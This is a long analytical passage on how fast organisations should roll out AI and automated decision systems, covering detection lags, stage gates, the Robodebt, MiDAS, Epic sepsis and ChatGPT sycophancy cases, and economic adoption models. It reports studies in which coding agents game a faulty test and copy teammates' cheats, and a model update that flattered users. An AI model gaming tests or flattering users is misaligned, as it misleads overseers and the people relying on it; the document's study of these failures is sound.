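Frequent, visible errors are easy to discover. If a system misreads the date on every fiftieth form, even a tiny pilot will expose the fault on its first morning. Starting small prevents tens of thousands of failures in this case, but the benefit comes within days, and a year of gradual growth afterwards adds no protection against this fault. Crashes are the equivalent for driverless cars. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that about a month of crash-free driving by their hypothetical fleet would be enough to show that it crashes no more often than human drivers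 do.

Slower growth in use delays the discovery of rare errors. At 1,000 uses a day, a fault that occurs once in a million uses will probably go unnoticed for years, and the agency may well have replaced the system by then. A slow rollout also produces fewer of these failures, so the delay does no harm as long as use stays low. It becomes dangerous when managers take the years without a failure as proof of safety and then expand use a hundredfold. If a single failure would be catastrophic, even a perfect response would come too late, and slower growth only postpones the event.

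Researchers can estimate the risk of some rare failures before they occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model may behave well in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They measured the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so, whereas an ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful. They then extrapolated from the riskiest requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

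The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, and it requires someone to name the harmful behaviour in advance. Developers of driverless cars can instead count near misses or the times a human driver had to take over. These are common enough to measure, but Bishop and colleagues note that researchers are still working out how they relate to accidents.

When errors take time to show, slower use limits the damage, though it does little to bring discovery forward. A claimant wrongly refused in January may not win an appeal until April. The agency learns nothing from the case during those 90 days, and processing more claims cannot shorten the wait. At 1,000 uses a day, about 10 more failures accumulate before the repair, compared with about 1,040 at 100,000 uses a day.

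Stage gates can fail badly when errors take time to appear, because a gate only tests for delayed errors if the stage lasts longer than the delay. Suppose the agency starts at 1,000 uses a day and doubles the volume every 30 days if no failure has appeared. By day 90 it has run 210,000 uses, passed two gates and reached a third with a clean record. A manager who applied the rule of three to that record would put the failure rate below 1 in 70,000. But if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about 21 failures have already happened but not yet appeared. The manager has counted cases that are too recent to have shown a failure. Almost none are old enough by day 90, so the usable sample is close to zero.

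### Errors that appear only at scale

Some errors appear only when use is large. Congestion is a familiar cause. An appeals office that can handle 20 wrongful refusals a week may be overwhelmed by 200. Interaction between AI agents is another cause, because agents read and build on each other's work, and a group of them can behave in ways that no single agent does.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple game. In each round, two agents from a group of copies of the same language model each chose one of two words and scored points if they matched. Some groups developed a shared preference even though single agents had none. In one case, agents running Meta's Llama model favoured one word when alone but settled on the other in groups of six or more. Above a certain size, groups that reached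 agreement always agreed on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no single pilot size would reveal every such effect. The larger groups were simulations built from the models' measured response probabilities, and choosing words is very different from deciding claims.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something closer to ordinary work. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem and several tests of its code. One test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code that passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that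 the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, where an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour the rate was 44%, compared with 2% among the rest. The number of agents stayed the same, so a cap on volume would not have stopped the rise.

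A pilot with one agent would not have revealed this spread, but it could have revealed the underlying weakness, because agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the tests would be accepted. Team size alone did not cause the spread, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the shared record was empty and they had nothing to copy. A staged rollout can therefore catch this kind of error early, with a team of four, but only if the pilot agents share their work as agents in the full system will. Such a pilot would reveal more than testing a thousand agents separately.

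Many agents copied the cheat even after it was caught. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Undoing such an error means removing the copies as well as stopping the source.

The results varied by model and task. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, cheating also disappeared on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a planted flaw, so the study shows that an error can spread this way but gives little evidence of how often that happens in real organisations.

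### What has to be in place

Slower growth gives people more time to find faults, but they have to look for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If caseworkers check only one decision in ten, 30,000 uses with no reported failures count as 3,000 under the rule of three, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The effective sample is smaller still if the caseworkers miss errors in the decisions they check.

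The organisation must also log its errors and the number of uses. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that US rules require companies to report crashes of driverless cars but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for companies that don't. Similarly, a benefits agency that counts successful appeals but not automated decisions can't calculate how often those decisions are overturned.

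Logs also need to record the type of error. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can either brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, even an assessor who tries to read the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A benefits office would make a similar mistake if it counted wrongful refusals and wrongful payments together.

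A clean record is also weak evidence about the next stage if the system changes in between. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that road-test statistics usually assume a constant failure rate, yet developers typically update driverless cars during testing. If a supplier replaces the language model inside a claims system, the agency may have to start its record again from zero. Bishop and colleagues warn that even attempts to fix machine-learning systems may raise the failure rate.

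New users, like new software, can make a system's past record less informative, for example when an agency extends the system from city offices to farming areas with more seasonal workers. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much of an old record carries over when a driverless car moves to a new setting, in an example where the new setting has fewer adverse scenarios. With 200 clean scenarios from the new setting and none from the old one, confidence in the car's safety was 84%. Adding a thousand clean scenarios from the old setting raised it to only about 90%, and more would have added little.

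Finally, the old process must still exist. Salako and Muhammad describe a design for driverless cars in which a monitor can reject the main system's plan and switch to a separate low-risk fallback. An agency's fallback is its caseworkers. If each can handle 20 claims a day, returning 1,000 daily claims to manual work takes 50 people, and returning 100,000 takes 5,000. If the agency has let those people go and needs 90 days to hire and train replacements, the fault in the worked example occurs another 900 times. While AI handles only 1% of the claims, the agency still employs the people who handle the other 99%.

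## Cases in which use grew faster than errors were found

The arithmetic of the safety margin predicts that if an organisation expands a faulty system quickly, the system will harm many people before anyone can stop it. Four cases test this prediction: two benefit systems, a hospital model and a chatbot update.

Neither benefit system used machine learning. The Australian inquiry into one of them, Robodebt, asked a partner at the consultancy Deloitte for a technical study. According to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023), the partner found only basic automation that could not learn from its mistakes. Both are still useful tests because the arithmetic depends on how many decisions a fault can affect, not on the type of software. Inquiries and courts have also examined both in unusual detail.

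### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, which the press called Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. It compared the income people reported each fortnight with the annual pay their employers reported to the tax office. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the system usually spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as the person's real fortnightly income.

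Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of a tax year, loses the job and correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights. Averaging the annual income over 26 fortnights assigns $1,000 to each, so the person appears to have failed to report $13,000 while on benefits.

Before the Robodebt scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. The online system began in July 2016 with about 1,000 people, and in September the department started sending 20,000 letters a week. These figures come from the final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes a press release in which the minister presented the increase as a success.

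The first warnings came almost two years before the full launch. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. That year the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed.

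Pilots in 2015 covered 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond, far more than the department had assumed. A full launch would therefore apply averaging to most people by default. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but their general manager told them it would not go forward. A summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes these events.

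The errors were detected at most about four months after the full launch. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, received many about the scheme in October 2016, and by January 2017 newspapers were reporting many debts that were demonstrably wrong. Officials knew about the problem from the department's own evidence before the system repeated it on a large scale, so for them there was no lag in detection.

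Correcting the error took nearly three years. Officials suspended averaging for some reviews between February and August 2017, then resumed it. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income could not prove a debt and a claimant had taken the matter to the Federal Court.

Robodebt raised 794,000 false and unlawful debts against about 526,000 people (University of Sydney, 2023). The government refunded $746 million to some 381,000 of them and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Some people whom the scheme had pursued died by suicide. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that a court approved a further $475 million in compensation in June 2026, and that payments for individually assessed claims should begin in mid-2028, nearly 12 years after the scheme's full launch.

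Keeping the scheme to 1,000 people for a few more months would probably have let staff find some of its faults. Scott Britton, a manager who helped to develop it, resisted the launch until he went on leave in September 2016, and the department launched while he was away. According to his evidence in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software was unfinished and the pilot had revealed problems that nobody had solved. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same job twice because an employer's name did not match. Nobody had tested its screens on users.

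Officials already knew about the averaging and concealed it, so more time would not have fixed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 during preparation of the Cabinet submission, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. When tribunals overturned debts based on averaging, the department corrected those cases but kept using the method. In November 2016 one of its lawyers advised waiving a debt of $2,495, partly because fighting the case would cost more than the debt and because the hearing might examine the averaging method.

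Even so, a slower scheme would have harmed fewer people. By January 27, 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system, which implies that the system covered about 131,000 people. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, the department would have reached about 8,000 between September and that date. But the volume of letters drew the attention of reporters, politicians and the Ombudsman within months, and an unlawful scheme that pursued 400 people a week might have gone unnoticed for longer.

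### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, on October 1, 2013. The software compared benefit claims with employers' wage reports and flagged discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, sometimes about benefits from several years earlier, and allowed 10 or 14 days to respond.

MiDAS recorded intentional fraud if the claimant did not reply in time. It did the same if the claimant ticked "I needed the money" as the reason for claiming, even if they had denied giving false information. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment. When an employer gave only a quarterly wage total, MiDAS spread it evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual pay. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes the process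 in detail.

It is uncertain how far exposure rose, because there is no good count of fraud findings before the launch. Courthouse News Service reports an immediate spike. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the system flagged 53,633 fraud cases between late 2013 and mid-2015.

An early warning came in May 2014, when a contractor, CSG, reported that older cases from the previous system often lacked supporting documents, according to Government Technology. Claimants sued in April 2015, 18 months after the launch, and the agency stopped automated fraud findings four months later, in August. The problem therefore took either 7 or 18 months to be recognized, depending on whether the contractor's report counts.

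Repairing the harm took much longer. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014. He protested on time, but the agency still seized his tax refund the following June. It withdrew its fraud accusation in September 2015 and later returned his money. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people in his position could seek damages. The Detroit Free Press reported a settlement in *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud suit* (2023), more than seven years after the automated findings had ended.

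In 2016, the state reviewed some of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. An earlier review of administrative court cases had confirmed fraud in 8%, according to the Detroit Metro Times. Examiners later overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire.

The agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period when MiDAS ran without human backup, but the number of fully automated findings is disputed. In the court record, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been automated. If the total was near the 67,000 people in the proposed class action, that would be roughly 10,000 findings, half the number of false accusations the agency acknowledged. The sources probably define automation differently, since staff could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire.

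If 93% of findings were wrong, a caseworker who rechecked ten in the first week would have found about nine mistakes. But the agency had set out to automate as much of the claims process as possible, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), and CSG had recommended automation to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

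Slower expansion would have reduced the number of accusations, but might not have revealed the fault if the agency had only waited for complaints. An examiner opened a fraud case against Patti Jo Cahoo in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to an online account. Cahoo says she never saw it. The fraud finding, with a penalty of $28,380, came a year later. If the agency had reviewed cases after 90 days to decide whether to expand further, it would have counted hers as trouble-free.

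### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe, was already in use at hundreds of American hospitals when independent researchers published a large test of it. Nobody has published how many hospitals started using it each year, so its growth is hard to measure.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. It caught 33% of sepsis cases. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic, the model's developer, had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

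The model produced alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, so doctors had many alerts to check. They had little to gain from checking them, because among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model caught only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

The study appeared in June 2021, 20 months after the end of the period its data covered. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures are for the old version, so they do not show how well the current one works.

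The number of people harmed is unknown. Wong and colleagues measured predictions rather than deaths, and a missed alert harms a patient only if the staff would have acted sooner with a better system or no system.

Slower adoption would have achieved little unless hospitals had also checked the sepsis model. When the model misses a case, no alert appears and nobody complains, so frequent misses can go unnoticed. A hospital that compared the model's scores for its last 100 sepsis patients with their diagnoses would have seen the problem before using the model in patient care.

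### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

For generative AI, the best-documented case may be an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in enough detail to measure both lags in days. It is a company's account of its own mistake, and it concerns a release rather than an organisation's decision to adopt AI. However, any office whose staff used ChatGPT received the update without choosing to.

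OpenAI first gave the new version to a small share of users to compare it with the old one. It began the full release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day, when ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users. The first warning came before the release, when expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version.

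By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and about two more to correct it. It did not estimate how many people the update harmed.

A longer trial might not have changed the decision, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases checked for flattery. The company said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when other measures looked good. The harm in April was limited because OpenAI could restore the old version within a day.

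### Failures of pace and failures of will

In all four cases, someone had evidence of the problem, or could have obtained it cheaply, while use was still small.

| Case | Early evidence | Full-scale use | Stop or revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice and a test of averaged debts, 2014 | September 2016 | November 2019 |
| MiDAS | A recheck of the first few findings, had anyone made one | October 2013 | August 2015 |
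| Epic sepsis model | A test on a hospital's past patients, had the hospital made one | Hundreds of hospitals by 2021 | Revised version, 2022 |
| ChatGPT update | Testers' doubts before release | April 25, 2025 | April 28–29, 2025 |

These cases favour stage gates over simple speed limits, because in Michigan and in many hospitals nobody was looking for errors. A gate that required staff to recheck 50 decisions would have stopped MiDAS even if the agency had planned to expand it in a week.

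The cases also differ in what the organisation did once it knew about the errors. Some organisations act on the evidence, but too late because use has grown so fast, while others have the evidence and carry on. OpenAI reversed its update within days of recognising the problem, so its failure was mainly one of pace and testing. Robodebt's managers kept averaging incomes for almost three years after the public outcry. MiDAS falls in between. The agency stopped within months of the lawsuit, but its revenue from fraud penalties had grown sharply, according to the Detroit Metro Times, which gave it little reason to look for mistakes sooner.

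A pace limit can help against a failure of will only if someone outside the organisation controls the next step. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An outside check on Robodebt had already failed when the Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, relied heavily on what the departments supplied, and reported that the debts were accurate on the available information. Officials then cited that report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. An auditor who had recalculated 100 debts from payslips would have depended less on the officials' honesty.

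### What case histories leave out

People documented these cases because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often fast adoption fails. Suppose 800 rollouts are fast and 200 are slow, and 1% of each group ends in disaster. That makes eight fast disasters and two slow ones. A researcher who studied only the disasters would find that 80% followed a fast rollout, even though speed made no difference. To learn whether speed matters, the researcher would also have to count the rollouts that ended well.

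Harmless rollouts rarely lead to an inquiry. Many people remember the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty security update disabled millions of computers, but few could name an update that worked. Harm from slow adoption is even harder to see. If a hospital waits two years for a tool that would have caught a tumour, the patient's file will show a late diagnosis but not the missing tool. Harm from fast rollouts can also go unrecorded, as the case of the sepsis model shows, so the bias runs in both directions.

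Fast adoption appears to have gone well in at least one documented case. In October 2023 the Permanente Medical Group, a large physicians' organisation in California, gave its doctors software that listens to appointments and drafts the medical notes. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney et al., 2024) reports that 3,442 doctors used it in 303,266 appointments within ten weeks. Many of the doctors said it saved them time and let them pay more attention to their patients.

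The software made mistakes. In one case a doctor talked about scheduling a prostate examination, and the draft recorded that it had taken place. The doctor was supposed to read and correct each draft before it entered the patient's record, and so had a chance to catch most errors within minutes of being in the room with the patient. The software also had far less authority than MiDAS, which could accuse a claimant and begin collecting the money without a caseworker.

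The rollout covered many appointments, but the evaluation scored only 35 drafts in detail, which limits the evidence that it was safe. Those drafts averaged 48 points out of 50. Even if none of the 35 had contained a serious error, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such errors at about 9%.

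## How fast adoption should go according to economic models

Case histories such as Robodebt cannot settle how fast adoption should go, because nobody can rerun them at a slower pace. Economists instead model a technology's possible benefits and harms, and how people would learn about them, then calculate the best pace. Three recent models of AI and similar technologies reach different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether organisations can undo adoption and whether people discover harms through use or simply with time.

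### Waiting for news of a disaster

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks, and nobody knows at the start whether it will. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back to the old one. For example, secondary schools might be unable to withdraw language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

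A planner decides when each sector should switch. Waiting costs the extra output, but every year without a disaster is a reason to think that none is coming. Let μ be the probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, and λ the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike. By Bayes' rule, as long as nothing happens,

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set λ at 0.05, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. μ falls to 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3% after 40. It falls at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so people in the model learn only by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

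Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, growing at rates g_O and g_N. Damage after a disaster is d times N per year, η is the probability that a sector is stuck, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. If the new technology suits every sector equally well and d is at least 1, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

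The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The bracket is the trapped sector's loss, which is all the output it could have produced by going back to the old technology, plus the yearly excess of damage over output. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly amount that grows forever at rate g into its value today.

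The two sides are equal at a particular level of damage, which Acemoglu and Lensman call L:

L = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − O/N)/(μλη) − (O/N)/(ρ − g_O)]

Sectors whose level of danger, d, is below the threshold L should switch to the new technology, and the others should wait. L rises as μ falls and as the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so adoption begins in the safest sectors and reaches the most dangerous ones last.

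In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set g_O at 2%, ρ at 4% and η at one half. Damage is spread evenly across sectors, from one to five times output. The two technologies start out equally productive, and the new one's productivity then grows at either 2.6% or 3.8% a year. In year 30 of the slower case, the yearly gain from switching is about 16% of N. A sector whose damage would be twice its output should switch, because its expected loss is 15% of N, but a sector whose damage would be three times its output should wait, because its expected loss is 24%.

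Their formula gives these paths:

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | The same, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. In both, adoption stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply, because the planner wants to be fairly sure that no disaster is coming before allowing the dangerous sectors to adopt AI.

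These dates depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The starting probability of 20% is the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, doubled to allow for lesser disasters. The damage range and the share of stuck sectors are assumptions. Another assumption is that the new technology starts out only as productive as the old one, so waiting loses no output at first. If it started about 22% more productive, the first sectors should switch after about 2 years instead of 18, though full adoption at 2.6% growth would still take about 35 years.

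### Why faster improvement can mean slower adoption

The technology that grows at 3.8% is better than the slower-growing one in every year, and the planner starts using it sooner, in about year 9. But from about year 22 on, the planner should use it in fewer sectors than the slower-growing one.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so the losses in a sector that is stuck with it grow every year, without end. At a discount rate of 4%, a yearly loss that starts at $1 and grows at 2.6% costs $71 in today's money. If it grows at 3.8%, it costs $500. Faster growth also increases the benefits, but mostly in the distant future, so a delay of a few years gives up little of the increase. Faster growth therefore adds much more to the loss from being stuck than to the loss from waiting.

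The result disappears if damage does not grow. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman repeat the example with damage fixed at its starting level. Adoption should then be much quicker at both growth rates, and quicker still when growth is faster. They consider growing damage more realistic for AI, since a more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands. That is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, but less obvious for a benefits system that miscalculates income, where a better model might make fewer mistakes and do no more harm with each one.

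The result also depends on the discount rate, which at 4% is barely above the growth rate of 3.8%. With a discount rate of 5%, the same formula puts full adoption at about 36 years for the slower-growing technology and 32 for the faster-growing one, so the order reverses. Gradual adoption is still optimal at 5%, but faster progress is no longer a reason to adopt more slowly, at least in this example.

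Irreversibility matters more than either. If every sector could switch back, η and the whole right side of the adoption condition would be zero, so every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive, however likely the disaster. If one sector in ten could not switch back, instead of one in two, full adoption at 2.6% growth would come after about 22 years, roughly half the original time.

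In this model, a sector that can switch back escapes unharmed only because everyone notices the disaster and acts immediately. Real organisations take time to detect and correct problems. Australia's government could have stopped Robodebt at any time, but until it did, the victims were no better off than if the system had been impossible to switch off.

### Firms, taxes and bans by sector

Firms adopt faster than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count only the square root of the true damage, so a firm whose sector faces damage of four times output acts as if the damage were twice output. With 2.6% growth, firms complete adoption after about 30 years. By year 30 they have switched in 92% of sectors, while the best share at that point is 29%. With 3.8% growth, they finish after about 40 years, which is about two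 decades too early.

A tax on use can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. Writing γ for the damage that a firm takes into account, the right yearly tax is

tax = μλη × (d − γ)N/(ρ − g_N)

The tax equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. For a firm that considers two of the four units of damage it could cause, the tax in the 2.6% case starts at 71% of the firm's output with the new technology and falls to 19% after 30 years without damage. To set the tax, the government therefore has to know how much damage each sector could cause and how much of it firms already consider.

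A single tax rate for all sectors is easier to run, but it cannot change the order in which they adopt AI. This is a problem when the most harmful uses do the least harm to the user. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A benefits agency that loses little from wrongful refusals is in a similar position. A uniform tax low enough to allow harmless uses would allow these harmful ones as well.

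For such cases they propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with potential damage below a chosen level may adopt the technology freely and the rest may not use it until a set date. They prove that some sandbox always beats leaving firms alone, provided firms ignore part of the damage. When firms in the most harmful sectors are the most eager to adopt, some sandbox also does at least as well as any uniform tax.

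Regulators more often use the word sandbox for a supervised trial. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this kind of sandbox in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator decides whether an algorithm can be released to the public immediately or must be tested first, and after a test it either releases or withdraws the algorithm. They find that this approach achieves the best possible outcome, but a tax equal to expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs.

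### When only use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans objects that people learn little about many of AI's harms by waiting. Economic Policy's summary of his argument lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess before real deployment. His model is in a draft, Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and the published version (2025) has the same conclusions.

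The model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses x, the share of possible uses in which people adopt AI. Full use brings a benefit b, but if AI is harmful, it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The planner believes AI is harmful with probability μ and discounts second-period results by a factor β. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows in the first period equals x, so adopting AI in 60% of possible uses gives a 60% chance of discovering the harm, and adopting it in none gives no chance.

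If people can reverse adoption, the planner stops all use when harm shows and otherwise moves to full use. The expected payoff is

V = x(b − μd) + β[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d]

Raising x by one unit adds b − μd, the expected net benefit in the first period, plus βμ(d − b), the value of being able to stop in time. Because V is a straight line in x, the best choice is all or nothing. Full use is best as long as

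μ ≤ (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

The 2024 draft misprints this limit with a minus sign in the denominator, but the version here follows from its own objective.

Take b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if μ were below b/d, or 0.25. With learning, the planner would adopt if μ were below about 0.39. If μ is 0.30, full use loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But there is a 0.7 probability that AI turns out to be safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which has an expected value of 0.63 after discounting. The expected net gain is 0.43, so it is worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe.

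Irreversible adoption changes the answer. If harm shows, the share x that has already adopted keeps suffering the net loss d − b, so the planner must subtract βμx²(d − b) from V. The best first-period use, where it lies between none and all, is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b))

With the same numbers and μ = 0.20, it is about 69%. Full use is best only when μ is below about 0.15, and the planner should not start at all when μ is above about 0.29.

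Losing the ability to reverse adoption reduces the expected payoff far more than choosing the wrong pace does. At μ = 0.20, the expected payoff is 0.92 with full, reversible use. If adoption is irreversible, the payoff falls to 0.43 at the best pace and 0.38 with full use from the start.

Gans compares learning by doing with lab learning, in which researchers may discover the harm during the first period even if nobody has adopted the technology. Lab learning is how he models Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. The table shows his results for how each kind of learning changes first-period use, compared with a world where nobody learns. The last two columns apply these results to the example, assuming a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding the harm if it exists. A planner is optimistic if μ is below 0.25.

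| Reversible? | How harm comes to light | Effect on first-period use | Best use at μ = 0.20 | Best use at μ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not before the second period ends | Baseline | 100% | 0% |
| Yes | Through use | Faster | 100% | 100% |
| Yes | In the laboratory | No change | 100% | 0% |
| No | Through use | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic | 69% | 45% |
| No | In the laboratory | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic | 0% | 0% |

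An optimist who can reverse adoption would use AI everywhere even if using it taught them nothing, so learning by doing strengthens the case for full use but doesn't change how much AI they use. The case for complete delay is strongest when adoption is irreversible and laboratory tests are good at detecting harm. At μ = 0.20, waiting is worthwhile only if laboratory tests would detect a real harm more than about 37% of the time.

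Gans argues that laboratory tests are most reliable when a product behaves in the world much as it does in the test, as drugs and building materials usually do. They are less reliable when the effect depends on how people respond. A trial of AI in schools might show that students lose motivation because teachers can no longer assess them properly, but miss the gains from personal tutoring that appear only after years. A delay based on the trial could then hold back something useful.

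The weak point in Gans's model is the assumption that the chance of finding a harm rises in proportion to use. For ordinary software faults, it rises much faster. In the earlier example of a national agency, running 1% of claims through the system gave a 95% chance of catching a rare fault within a month. Suppose a 1% pilot also has a 95% chance of revealing the harm in Gans's model, with μ at 0.20 and irreversible adoption. The planner's expected payoff is then about 0.69, well above the 0.43 under Gans's assumption. If adoption is reversible, full use still has a higher payoff, at 0.92.

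Learning by doing is therefore an argument for wide use only when small samples would not reveal the harm, as with effects on wages or public debate. A small trial is enough to reveal miscalculated incomes. Gans's advice to policymakers is closer to this view than his model is. He recommends more small-scale experiments in his commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), to identify harms while the damage can still be limited.

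### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows both kinds of learning at once. The two can interact, for example when a side effect of an early rollout becomes visible only after enough time. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down.

A regulator wants to influence the firm but knows no more than the firm does, and possibly much less. The firm also cares less about harm than society does, or gains more than society does if things go well. The regulator could respond with taxes, a fixed ceiling, a timetable or some combination.

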